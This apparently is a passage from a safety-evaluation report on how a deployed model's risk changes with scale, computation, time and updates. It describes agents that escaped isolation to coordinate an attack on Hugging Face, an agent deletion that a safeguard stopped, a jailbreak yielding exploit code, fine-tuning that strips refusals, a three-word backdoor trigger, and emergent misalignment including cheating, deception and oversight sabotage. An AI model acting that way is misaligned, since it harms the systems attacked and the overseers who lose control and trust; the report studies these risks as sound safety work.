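Misuse can grow faster than use when people share what they find. Let M be the number of users, q the chance that any one of them discovers a working jailbreak, and s the share of users who would misuse it if they knew about it. If a discovery quickly reaches everyone, the expected number of people misusing the system is

sM × (1 − (1 − q)^M)

The table takes q as 1 in 100,000 and s as 1 in 1,000.

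| Users | Chance that someone finds the jailbreak | Expected number misusing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 63 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 1,000 |

The first tenfold increase in users multiplies expected misuse by nearly a hundred, because more people are searching and more are ready to use what they find. Once discovery is almost certain, its probability can barely rise further, so expected misuse grows only in proportion to the number of users. A trial with 1,000 users would end without a discovery 99% of the time, but that result would be little evidence about the risk of a release to a million.

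AI agents can build on earlier successes too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model used the progress a different model had already made, which saved time and money. This was a single observation, but it suggests that starting each attacker from scratch in tests can overstate the time and money an attack takes.

For this pattern, a developer should count the accounts that keep trying to get past refusals, since ordinary users contribute little to finding jailbreaks. The follow-up test should assume that every attacker knows the best method anyone has found. Blocking a new jailbreak quickly can keep the number of misusers well below the figures in the table, so the developer needs to measure how long it takes to notice and block one.

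### When every copy fails together

Imagine that 1,000 companies use the same model to approve payments, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on a given day. The average is one failure a day whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than ten on the same day is about one in 100 million. If one flaw causes them all, most days have no failures, but about once every 1,000 days all 1,000 companies have one on the same day.

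In the theory of "algorithmic monoculture", which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces to Kleinberg and Raghavan, institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. Measured correlations are lower but still high. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared agents' errors on a set of 50 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model. For N agents whose errors have correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent agents is

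N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand copies would be equivalent to about 1.5, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows. In the experiment, a market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent at 70.2%. The experiment measured forecasting errors, and the correlation for dangerous failures could be higher or lower.

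Using models from several providers reduces risk less than one might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent.

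Risk grows with the number of important services that depend on one model, including services that use it under another company's brand. If a model starts as one bank's assistant and later serves half the banks in a country, the chance of a flaw may be unchanged, but the worst failure would do far more harm. Testers need to try unusual inputs that could affect many customers at once and check that the backup system does not run on the same model.

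### When use crosses a threshold

Reliance can make a system costly to switch off. Suppose an AI system processes x invoices a day and the company's staff have enough spare time to process c more by hand. If the system has to stop, the daily backlog is

max(0, x − c)

If the system processes 200 invoices a day and staff have spare capacity for 300, switching it off creates no backlog. If it processes 1,000 a day, switching it off creates a backlog that grows by 700 a day. If the company then cuts staff until their spare capacity is only 100, the backlog would grow by 900 a day, even though the system's workload has not changed. A manager who suspects a fault now has a strong reason to leave the system running while someone investigates, so the fault can do harm for longer.

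A company can test whether it can still do without an AI system by switching the system off for a day and seeing whether work continues. If work stops, an evaluation that assumed the system could be shut down quickly is no longer valid.

Access to critical assets can suddenly make an agent's mistakes much more severe. Anthropic grades harmful agent actions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. An agent that wrongly deletes data can therefore go from 0 to 7 once it has access to the production database. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped Claude from deleting resources inside the company, a deletion that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.

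A long record without failures on low-stakes work doesn't justify giving an AI system access to high-stakes assets. The system should be reassessed before it gets that access, since its first failure afterwards may do serious damage.

### What the Hugging Face incident showed about scale

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows that many agents together can behave very differently from one agent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in experiments that began on 8 July. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. More than 50 joined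 within a few hours of the first message. By the end of 13 July, agents on the board had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. METR attributes this partly to agents that ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Nine of the 30 agents whose records were randomly sampled had received work that traced back to it.

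In its technical report, OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join as their tasks grew harder and as they had more computation for reasoning. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

A per-query estimate made by running agents one at a time would have missed most of this. The test could not have recorded a joint attack, because a lone agent has no other agent to exchange messages with. An average over all 898 tasks would have hidden the much greater risk on the hardest ones. Multiplying one agent's risk by the number of agents would also have left out any influence they had on each other.

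When agents influence each other, a modest increase in their number can turn a minor problem into a very large one, as a simple model of contagion shows. Suppose each agent that joins a group has a 1 in 20,000 chance of drawing in each of the others. Among 10,000 agents, each one that joins draws in 0.5 others on average, and the group stops growing at about two agents. Among 18,000, the average is 0.9 and the group reaches about ten. Among 40,000, each agent draws in two others at first, and there is about an 80% chance that the group grows to include about 80% of all agents. The incident did not follow this model exactly, since only a small share of the agents joined.

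The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary products. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and most of the activity came from an internal research model that it never meant to release. In preliminary experiments afterwards, adding the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But even if harm grew only in proportion to use, a large enough increase in use would cancel that reduction. METR also cautions that its data were incomplete and that it had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

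For systems that run many agents at once, developers can count the agents that share a service or can reach one another, then run the test with a realistic number of agents on the same kind of shared infrastructure, inside strict containment. Total load also matters. A few days before the attack, sustained activity by OpenAI's agents made a shared internal service unavailable.

### Computation allowed per task

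A model often succeeds at more tasks when it can work longer on each. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, it can use per task. If users can let the model use more tokens than the testers allowed, the evaluation may understate what the model can do for them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied this mainly in cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

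The effect varies with the kind of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares typical published budgets with much larger ones. Models could submit repeated answers, with and without being told whether each was correct. The table gives the average gain across six models, using the upper end where published budgets varied.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
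|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because their typical budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, hundreds of times more computation made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On a separate set of 71 cybersecurity tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

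AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A limit on computation therefore matters more for a cybersecurity evaluation than for one that tests medical advice. Such a limit also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

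A low token budget can still be useful for comparing models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute uses 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, although it knows this understates what models can do. In larger simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably have kept improving beyond that. A developer can track progress with the low-budget test but shouldn't use its score to decide whether a release is safe.

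If success rises by a fixed amount g with each doubling, the success rate with a budget B is approximately

success at B = success at B₀ + g × log₂(B/B₀)

where B₀ is the budget in the original test. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. This implies a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. With 16 million tokens, or three doublings, the success rate would be about 21%. An eightfold rise in users' budgets would therefore make success about four times as likely, without any change in the model or the number of queries. The formula applies only over the range where the curve is rising steadily, and a score of zero at a low budget gives no indication of when the rise will begin.

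Computation per task can be a separate trigger for re-evaluation. A developer records the largest budget it tested and repeats the evaluation when users' largest budgets exceed it. It should track a high percentile, such as the 99.9th, because the median may barely change, as happened in Claude Code. If the success rate was still rising when the original test stopped, the developer should treat the score as a minimum and set the trigger below the tested budget, to leave time for a larger test.

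Such a test can be affordable. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. At that average, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550. Much larger token limits or more elaborate tasks would cost more.

A provider might try to avoid this by limiting the tokens in each session. But a user can summarise the work so far and continue in a new session, much as McFadyen and colleagues' software replaced earlier steps with a summary when the record grew too long. The limit makes a long task more expensive and less convenient but may not prevent it. Developers also need to test behaviour at larger token budgets, because OpenAI's agents became more likely to go beyond their instructions the longer they worked.

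### Counting use in practice

A provider that runs the model on its own servers can count some of these quantities directly, but each count has gaps.

| Quantity | What the provider can count | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Accounts, and accounts with repeated refusals | People who share a business account, or one person with several |
| Agent actions | Requests to use a tool | Whether the action was real or part of a simulation |
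| Computation per task | Tokens per session in its own products | Tasks spread across requests that it cannot link |
| Permissions | Settings in its own products | Access that customers grant on their own systems |
| Links to other systems | Tools listed in a request | What those tools connect to, including other agents |
| Reliance | How often users approve, reject or interrupt actions | Staff cuts and the loss of manual backups |

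Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code but has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent's work. It therefore cannot measure computation per task for many of the agents that customers build. It estimated that 73% of API actions had some human involvement, but treats this as an upper limit because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Human review may also happen later in a customer's own software, where Anthropic cannot see it.

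To protect privacy, Anthropic's analysis also leaves out groups of similar actions that involve too few customers, so it could miss a dangerous use that only a handful of people have discovered. A trigger for repeating evaluations after rare misuse therefore needs a separate monitoring system that can detect a single case.

Customers can track much of the use that the provider misses. A company that builds an agent knows which databases it can change, how many copies run together and whether staff could take over its work. The provider can require large customers to report when these change, or customers can set their own triggers for repeating an evaluation. Both approaches depend on working logs. When AISI tried autonomous agents on a test version of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of their activity. OpenAI did not connect its agents' activity to the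 Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Before relying on a count, an organisation can run a known number of agent actions and check that the log records them all.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer sees almost none of its use, including queries, token budgets, permissions and further training. Download counts don't show whether a copy is unused or serves a million people. Companies that host the model can measure use only on their own servers. The developer also can't withdraw copies that people already have. It therefore has to test before release for the heaviest use it can reasonably expect, with the largest token budget, widest permissions and most skilled users, because it may never learn when that use begins.

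## What changes with calendar time when the model stays the same

A model's weights do not change on their own, so if a developer leaves a system alone for a year and people use it no more than before, any added risk must come from outside. Users and attackers can find better prompts, build better tools around the model and share jailbreaks. The systems that attackers can target also change, and testers learn to find abilities that earlier tests missed.

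Adding a tool to the system is an update when the developer does it, but customers and attackers can also build tools on their own computers. Those tools leave the developer's system unchanged, and the developer may never hear about them. Calendar time is a rough substitute for counting these outside changes.

### How much better methods added to older models

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys "post-training enhancements", techniques that improve a model after its initial training. These include prompts, tools, better fine-tuning data, ways of choosing among several answers, and scaffolding (software that organises a model's reasoning or coordinates several copies of it).

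To compare the techniques, they estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training computation a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

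| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training computation) | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | none | about 10 times |
| An agent program that searches through many attempts | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | about 0.05% | about 200 times |

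Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4. A technique that used 0.1% of that computation would cost about $50,000, excluding labour. Prompts and agent programs need no training, so anyone with ordinary access to a model can try them.

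GPT-3.5 with the agent program in the table outscored GPT-4 with simple prompts on a set of programming problems. A tester who had cleared GPT-3.5 of some coding risk because it was weaker than GPT-4 would have had to reconsider, even though GPT-3.5's weights had not changed.

The individual figures are uncertain because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers who introduced each technique may have chosen tests on which it did well. Gains also depend on the task. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved people's ratings of how well it did so by as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in computation would have, but it brought no gain on many standard language tests. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining several techniques yields less than the product of their separate gains.

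Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so attackers can't get the same gains again by adding them. For a model on sale today, the important figure is how much capability better methods can still add.

### What better methods still add

The experiments with larger token budgets described earlier are one recent measurement of this. In them, McFadyen and colleagues also let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 submit up to 999 answers in each attempt at a task. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised success rates by amounts ranging from 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

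Larger budgets barely raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench Hard, but repeated answers added about 14 points on both. For HealthBench, the repeated-answers comparison used a pass mark instead of the usual points scale. A tester who tried only larger budgets could have wrongly concluded that these models could not score much higher.

Feedback made a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised the score by 25.2 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Attackers often get this kind of feedback from the attempt itself, because an exploit either gives them access or fails.

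These figures count a task as solved if any answer was right, which favours the model. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A single model may also have limited room to improve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most later models. In a simulated 32-step network attack, the oldest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also levelled off before it reached the token limit, probably because it could not complete the remaining steps. Better methods may therefore help an old model less than a new one. But McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, and a different method could lead to further improvement.

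These experiments compare methods at one date, so they don't show how much a fixed model's performance improves per year. A developer can measure that by repeating the same dangerous-capability tests on an unchanged released model each quarter, using the best methods available at the time. Since the model is fixed, any rise in scores beyond sampling noise must come from the methods.

### When the earlier test was too weak

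A higher score on a repeat test doesn't always mean the risk has risen, because the first test may have missed abilities the model already had. Testers originally gave models about 100,000 tokens for each FrontierMath problem, a tenth of what later became usual. McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the newer models still improved when given more tokens than the later limit.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on how models produce answers and how testers score them, reports that one model scored 0.08% on a mathematics test when its answers were limited to eight tokens and 93.18% when the limit was 1,024. The shorter limit cut off almost every response before it reached an answer. The book calls the size of the gap unusual, and no competent safety tester would set a limit of eight tokens. But a limit of 1 million tokens also stops a model from finishing a task that needs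 5 million, and the resulting failure looks the same as inability.

The developer needs to know which explanation is right. If someone has invented a new technique, the risk rose when the technique appeared. If the better test has revealed an ability that users could already reach, the risk has existed since release, and the developer has to search past use for harm as well as protect against future harm.

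Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a capability level below the dangerous one. How long the buffer lasts depends on how fast enhancement methods improve.

Suppose a company restricts a model once it succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time, because the company believes the danger begins at 30%. The model scores 8% at release, and better methods add four percentage points a month. It passes 10% after two weeks and reaches 30% after five and a half months. A test at three months would show a score of 20% and leave two and a half months to act, while a test at six months would come two weeks after the model reached 30%.

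### Attackers who learn and new targets

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed risk models rather than evaluations. Risk models trace the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate how likely each step is. Most of them describe one likely attack against one assumed defence. Real attacks can last for hours, days or weeks while both sides respond to each other, and attackers and defenders also change their practices from month to month.

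This is expert judgement, with no measurement of how quickly attackers improve. There is some measured evidence that AI agents improve with practice. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes EdgeBench, a test from the technology company ByteDance that measures how fast agents improve at a task. Older and newer agents do about equally well on its tasks at first, so a test that scored only first attempts would have rated them about equal. The speed of improvement, however, doubled every three months from older agents to newer ones.

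New targets can raise the risk even if attackers learn nothing. Suppose a model can reliably break into an outdated type of control device that 50 water companies use on closed networks. If ten of them connect the device to the internet so that staff can work from home, the number of exposed targets rises from zero to ten. The risk can also fall over time, because if the manufacturer then fixes the flaw that the model exploits and all ten companies install the fix, the number returns to zero. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the general point that new routes of attack can require new protections even when a model's capabilities stay the same.

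Uplift studies, which measure how much more people achieve with a model than without it, also become harder to run over time. Jackson and colleagues expect that data on attacks carried out without AI will become scarce as AI becomes part of ordinary work. Evaluators would then have to recruit people and keep AI away from some of them to get a comparison, which costs more than using data from past incidents.

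### What an interval allows

If the length of task that the leading AI systems can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) after t months.

| Time since the last test | Growth in task length | If it began at 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 12 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 17 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 28 hours |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 80 hours |

Test tasks of up to 20 hours would be too short for the leading systems after four months. A test set meant to last a year would need tasks of up to 80 hours from the start.

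This growth is across successive models. The model that handled 10-hour tasks in January may still handle only 10-hour tasks in July, while a newer one handles 28-hour tasks. The Remote Labor Index, a test of projects that resemble real remote work, also compares successive models. The Center for AI Safety reports that the best model completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in October 2025, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 16.1% about eight months later. That is equivalent to doubling roughly every three months, but because the figures come from two different models, the increase could have happened without either one improving after its release.

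A developer can therefore use the doubling time to estimate how fast tests and threats go out of date, but not how fast its own deployed model is improving. Newer models can still raise the deployed model's risk indirectly, because an attacker can use one to plan an attack or write better prompts for the older model, much as one model in RAND's tests built on another's progress.

Newer models can also reduce the risk that an older one adds. If every attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing the older model protects few people. Google DeepMind's safety policy lets the company consider this when deciding whether a release is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that this ties the standard to what other companies do instead of to the actual level of risk. Five companies could each justify keeping a dangerous model on sale because the other four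 do.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A new jailbreak can appear well before the next scheduled test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such case. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

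Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks potentially harmful requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reported that the controls had been removed but called US AI policy "still a mess".

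A rule of one test every 90 days would have set the first repeat for 7 September. Even a weekly rule would have set it for 16 June, four days after the suspension. Repeating the pre-release tests sooner might not have helped either, because they would have found the jailbreak only if they included something like Amazon's prompts. The model didn't change in the three days between release and suspension, so the weakness was already there at release. Outsiders found it because they were looking for new jailbreaks.

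The government and Anthropic judged the jailbreak differently. The Center for AI Safety attributes the order to national security concerns about the models' cybersecurity abilities, and notes that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block such use. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had deliberately set the safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and argued that the jailbreak had unlocked only some of those.

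Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also says government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But strong safeguards can still have gaps, and the government had reason to worry about them when the model could do far more than the report had demonstrated. Anthropic's comparison shows only that this gap gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

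There was no agreed scale to settle the question. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

These scores can change while the model and the jailbreak stay the same. The jailbreak becomes easier to find once someone posts it online, and it offers less beyond existing tools as other models become equally capable. A developer that decides a jailbreak is minor therefore needs to revisit that decision later.

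### Testing by the calendar or after events

The experts in Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally agreed that updates should follow substantive changes in the evidence rather than "fixed calendar schedules alone". Their examples include the release of a much more capable model, a newly documented attack campaign, a new evaluation result, and the failure of an assumption in the risk model. A schedule based only on dates could be too slow when much is changing and waste effort when little is.

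The Fable 5 case supports the first half of that argument. No practical testing interval would have been short enough, and it would have made no sense to wait for the next scheduled test after Amazon's report.

The news that should change a risk model often comes from outside, such as a report of an attack or the announcement of a new model. Waiting for news works less well for evaluations, because evidence that an old model can do more than anyone thought may not exist until somebody tests it again. In its assessment of Google DeepMind's policy, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that the frequency of testing should not depend on noticing a jump in capability. Finding such jumps is one of the purposes of testing, so a company that waits to notice one may test too late.

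The two positions are compatible, since the workshop rejected only schedules that rely on the calendar alone. Event triggers allow a quick response to changes that someone notices, and a calendar limit restricts how long other changes can go undetected. Suppose ten outside changes a year matter to a system's risk and the developer notices eight. Event triggers alone could leave the other two undetected for as long as the system runs. Adding a test every 90 days would reveal each one within 90 days, and after about 45 on average, if the test can detect it.

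The scheduled test can detect such changes only if it uses the best prompts and agent programs now available, the jailbreaks people have found since the last test, and a new list of likely targets.

The concern about wasted effort raised at the workshop is fair, but a scheduled re-evaluation need not start with a full assessment. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording each assumption in a risk model, the evidence for it and the level of confidence in it. Threat reports, incident databases and usage logs can then show which assumptions may have failed. A developer could keep the same kind of list for an evaluation, then review it on the scheduled date and run a lighter evaluation with the newest methods. It would carry out a full assessment only if the review or the lighter evaluation found a possible problem.

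A calendar limit is also easier for outsiders to enforce. Anyone with access to the test records can check whether the time limit has passed, but often only the developer knows when it first noticed a change. Microsoft, for example, has committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, partly to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

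## How updates change a system's risk

An update is any change to a deployed system, and most developers make one before long. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model launched in ChatGPT. An update can change a system's risk on the day it goes live, whereas improvements in attackers' methods change it slowly.

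### The kinds of update

| Update | How it can add risk | How it can reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The model can do more, or behaves worse | The model resists misuse better |
| Fine-tuning | Refusals weaken, or bad behaviour spreads beyond the training topic | Good examples restore refusals |
| System prompt | New instructions change the model's tone, aims or limits | A developer can correct behaviour within hours |
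| Tools and memory | The system can take more actions and expose more private data | The system can look up current facts |
| Safeguards | A looser filter lets harmful requests through | A new filter blocks a known attack |
| Computation limit | The model completes longer harmful tasks | A lower limit makes those tasks more expensive |
| Compression | Accuracy falls on rare, severe cases | A smaller model can run on a company's own private hardware |
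| Serving software | Safety checks fail under heavy load | Spare capacity keeps the checks running |

Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights less precisely. *RADE* argues that a tiny average loss of accuracy can be harmful if the added errors fall on rare, severe cases. Suppose a medical assistant answers 10,000 test questions, 100 of them about emergencies, and gets all the emergencies right. If compression adds 30 errors, average accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. But if all 30 are in the emergencies, the assistant gets 30% of those wrong. *RADE* presents no experiment, so it can't show how often this happens. A developer can check for it by scoring the severe cases separately.

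Serving software allocates the system's memory and processors among users. *RADE* notes that under heavy traffic, a system near its limit may shorten its context or switch off a verifier, a component that checks answers. An evaluation on a quiet test server would not reveal this, so a developer needs to repeat it under realistic load.

Some updates leave the software unchanged. If a system looks up documents before it answers, someone can change its answers by editing a document. *RADE* warns that an answer based on an outdated or poisoned source can look more trustworthy because it comes with a citation.

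### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small amount of training can undo a model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on several datasets. They gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

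| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary requests and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary requests and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

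Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the obedience examples. A company with no harmful purpose might customise a model with datasets like Alpaca and Dolly, but training on them still made harmful answers several times as common.

The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. Changing the system prompt was therefore enough to vary GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 0% to 5.5%.

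Adding safety examples to the training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after training but did not return it to its original level. After training on Alpaca, the rate was 31.8% with no safety examples, 19.7% with 500 mixed in, and 22.1% with 1,000. The rate with 1,000 was still four times the starting rate.

A safety test run after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful answers when three particular words followed a request, and to refuse otherwise. On the standard test, 4.2% of its answers got the worst score, compared with 63.3% when the three words were added. A provider that lets customers upload their own training data therefore can't rely on the standard test alone.

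These models are now obsolete, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the results before publication so it could add protections. But later experiments found a broader problem in newer models.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect with other kinds of training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and asked it 44 questions chosen to reveal harmful intentions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

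The effect also occurs when the model has no bad examples to copy. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. When the grader rewarded wrong answers in one field, o3-mini became misaligned more broadly.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The most influential feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in the fine-tuned models, misaligned answers became less common. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Training it to give bad advice about cars may strengthen a character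 who gives bad advice about everything.

This feature sometimes revealed a change that the test missed. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data, misaligned answers appeared once about 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was incorrect. The feature became noticeably more active at 5%, when the test still showed no misalignment. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems also scored 0% for misalignment on the test, yet it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A developer who ran only that test would have seen no effect from either update.

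Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how often training on insecure code makes models misaligned. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one run. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that the original study's headline misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions its researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

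However, insecure code may be a fairly weak trigger. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports much higher rates of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on other narrow data. On 168 prompts from outside the training topic, the rate was 26.8% after training on medical data, 27.3% on sports data and 34.5% on finance data.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that some evaluation questions drew much worse answers than others after the same fine-tuning. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, developers could use that activity to choose which questions to retest first after an update.

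Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o version trained on insecure code and gave it fewer than 200 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, though, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original level even after longer training.

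### Comparing successive versions

Developers don't normally train models on deliberately bad data, so these experiments can't show whether ordinary updates make systems more dangerous. Comparisons of released versions provide better evidence.

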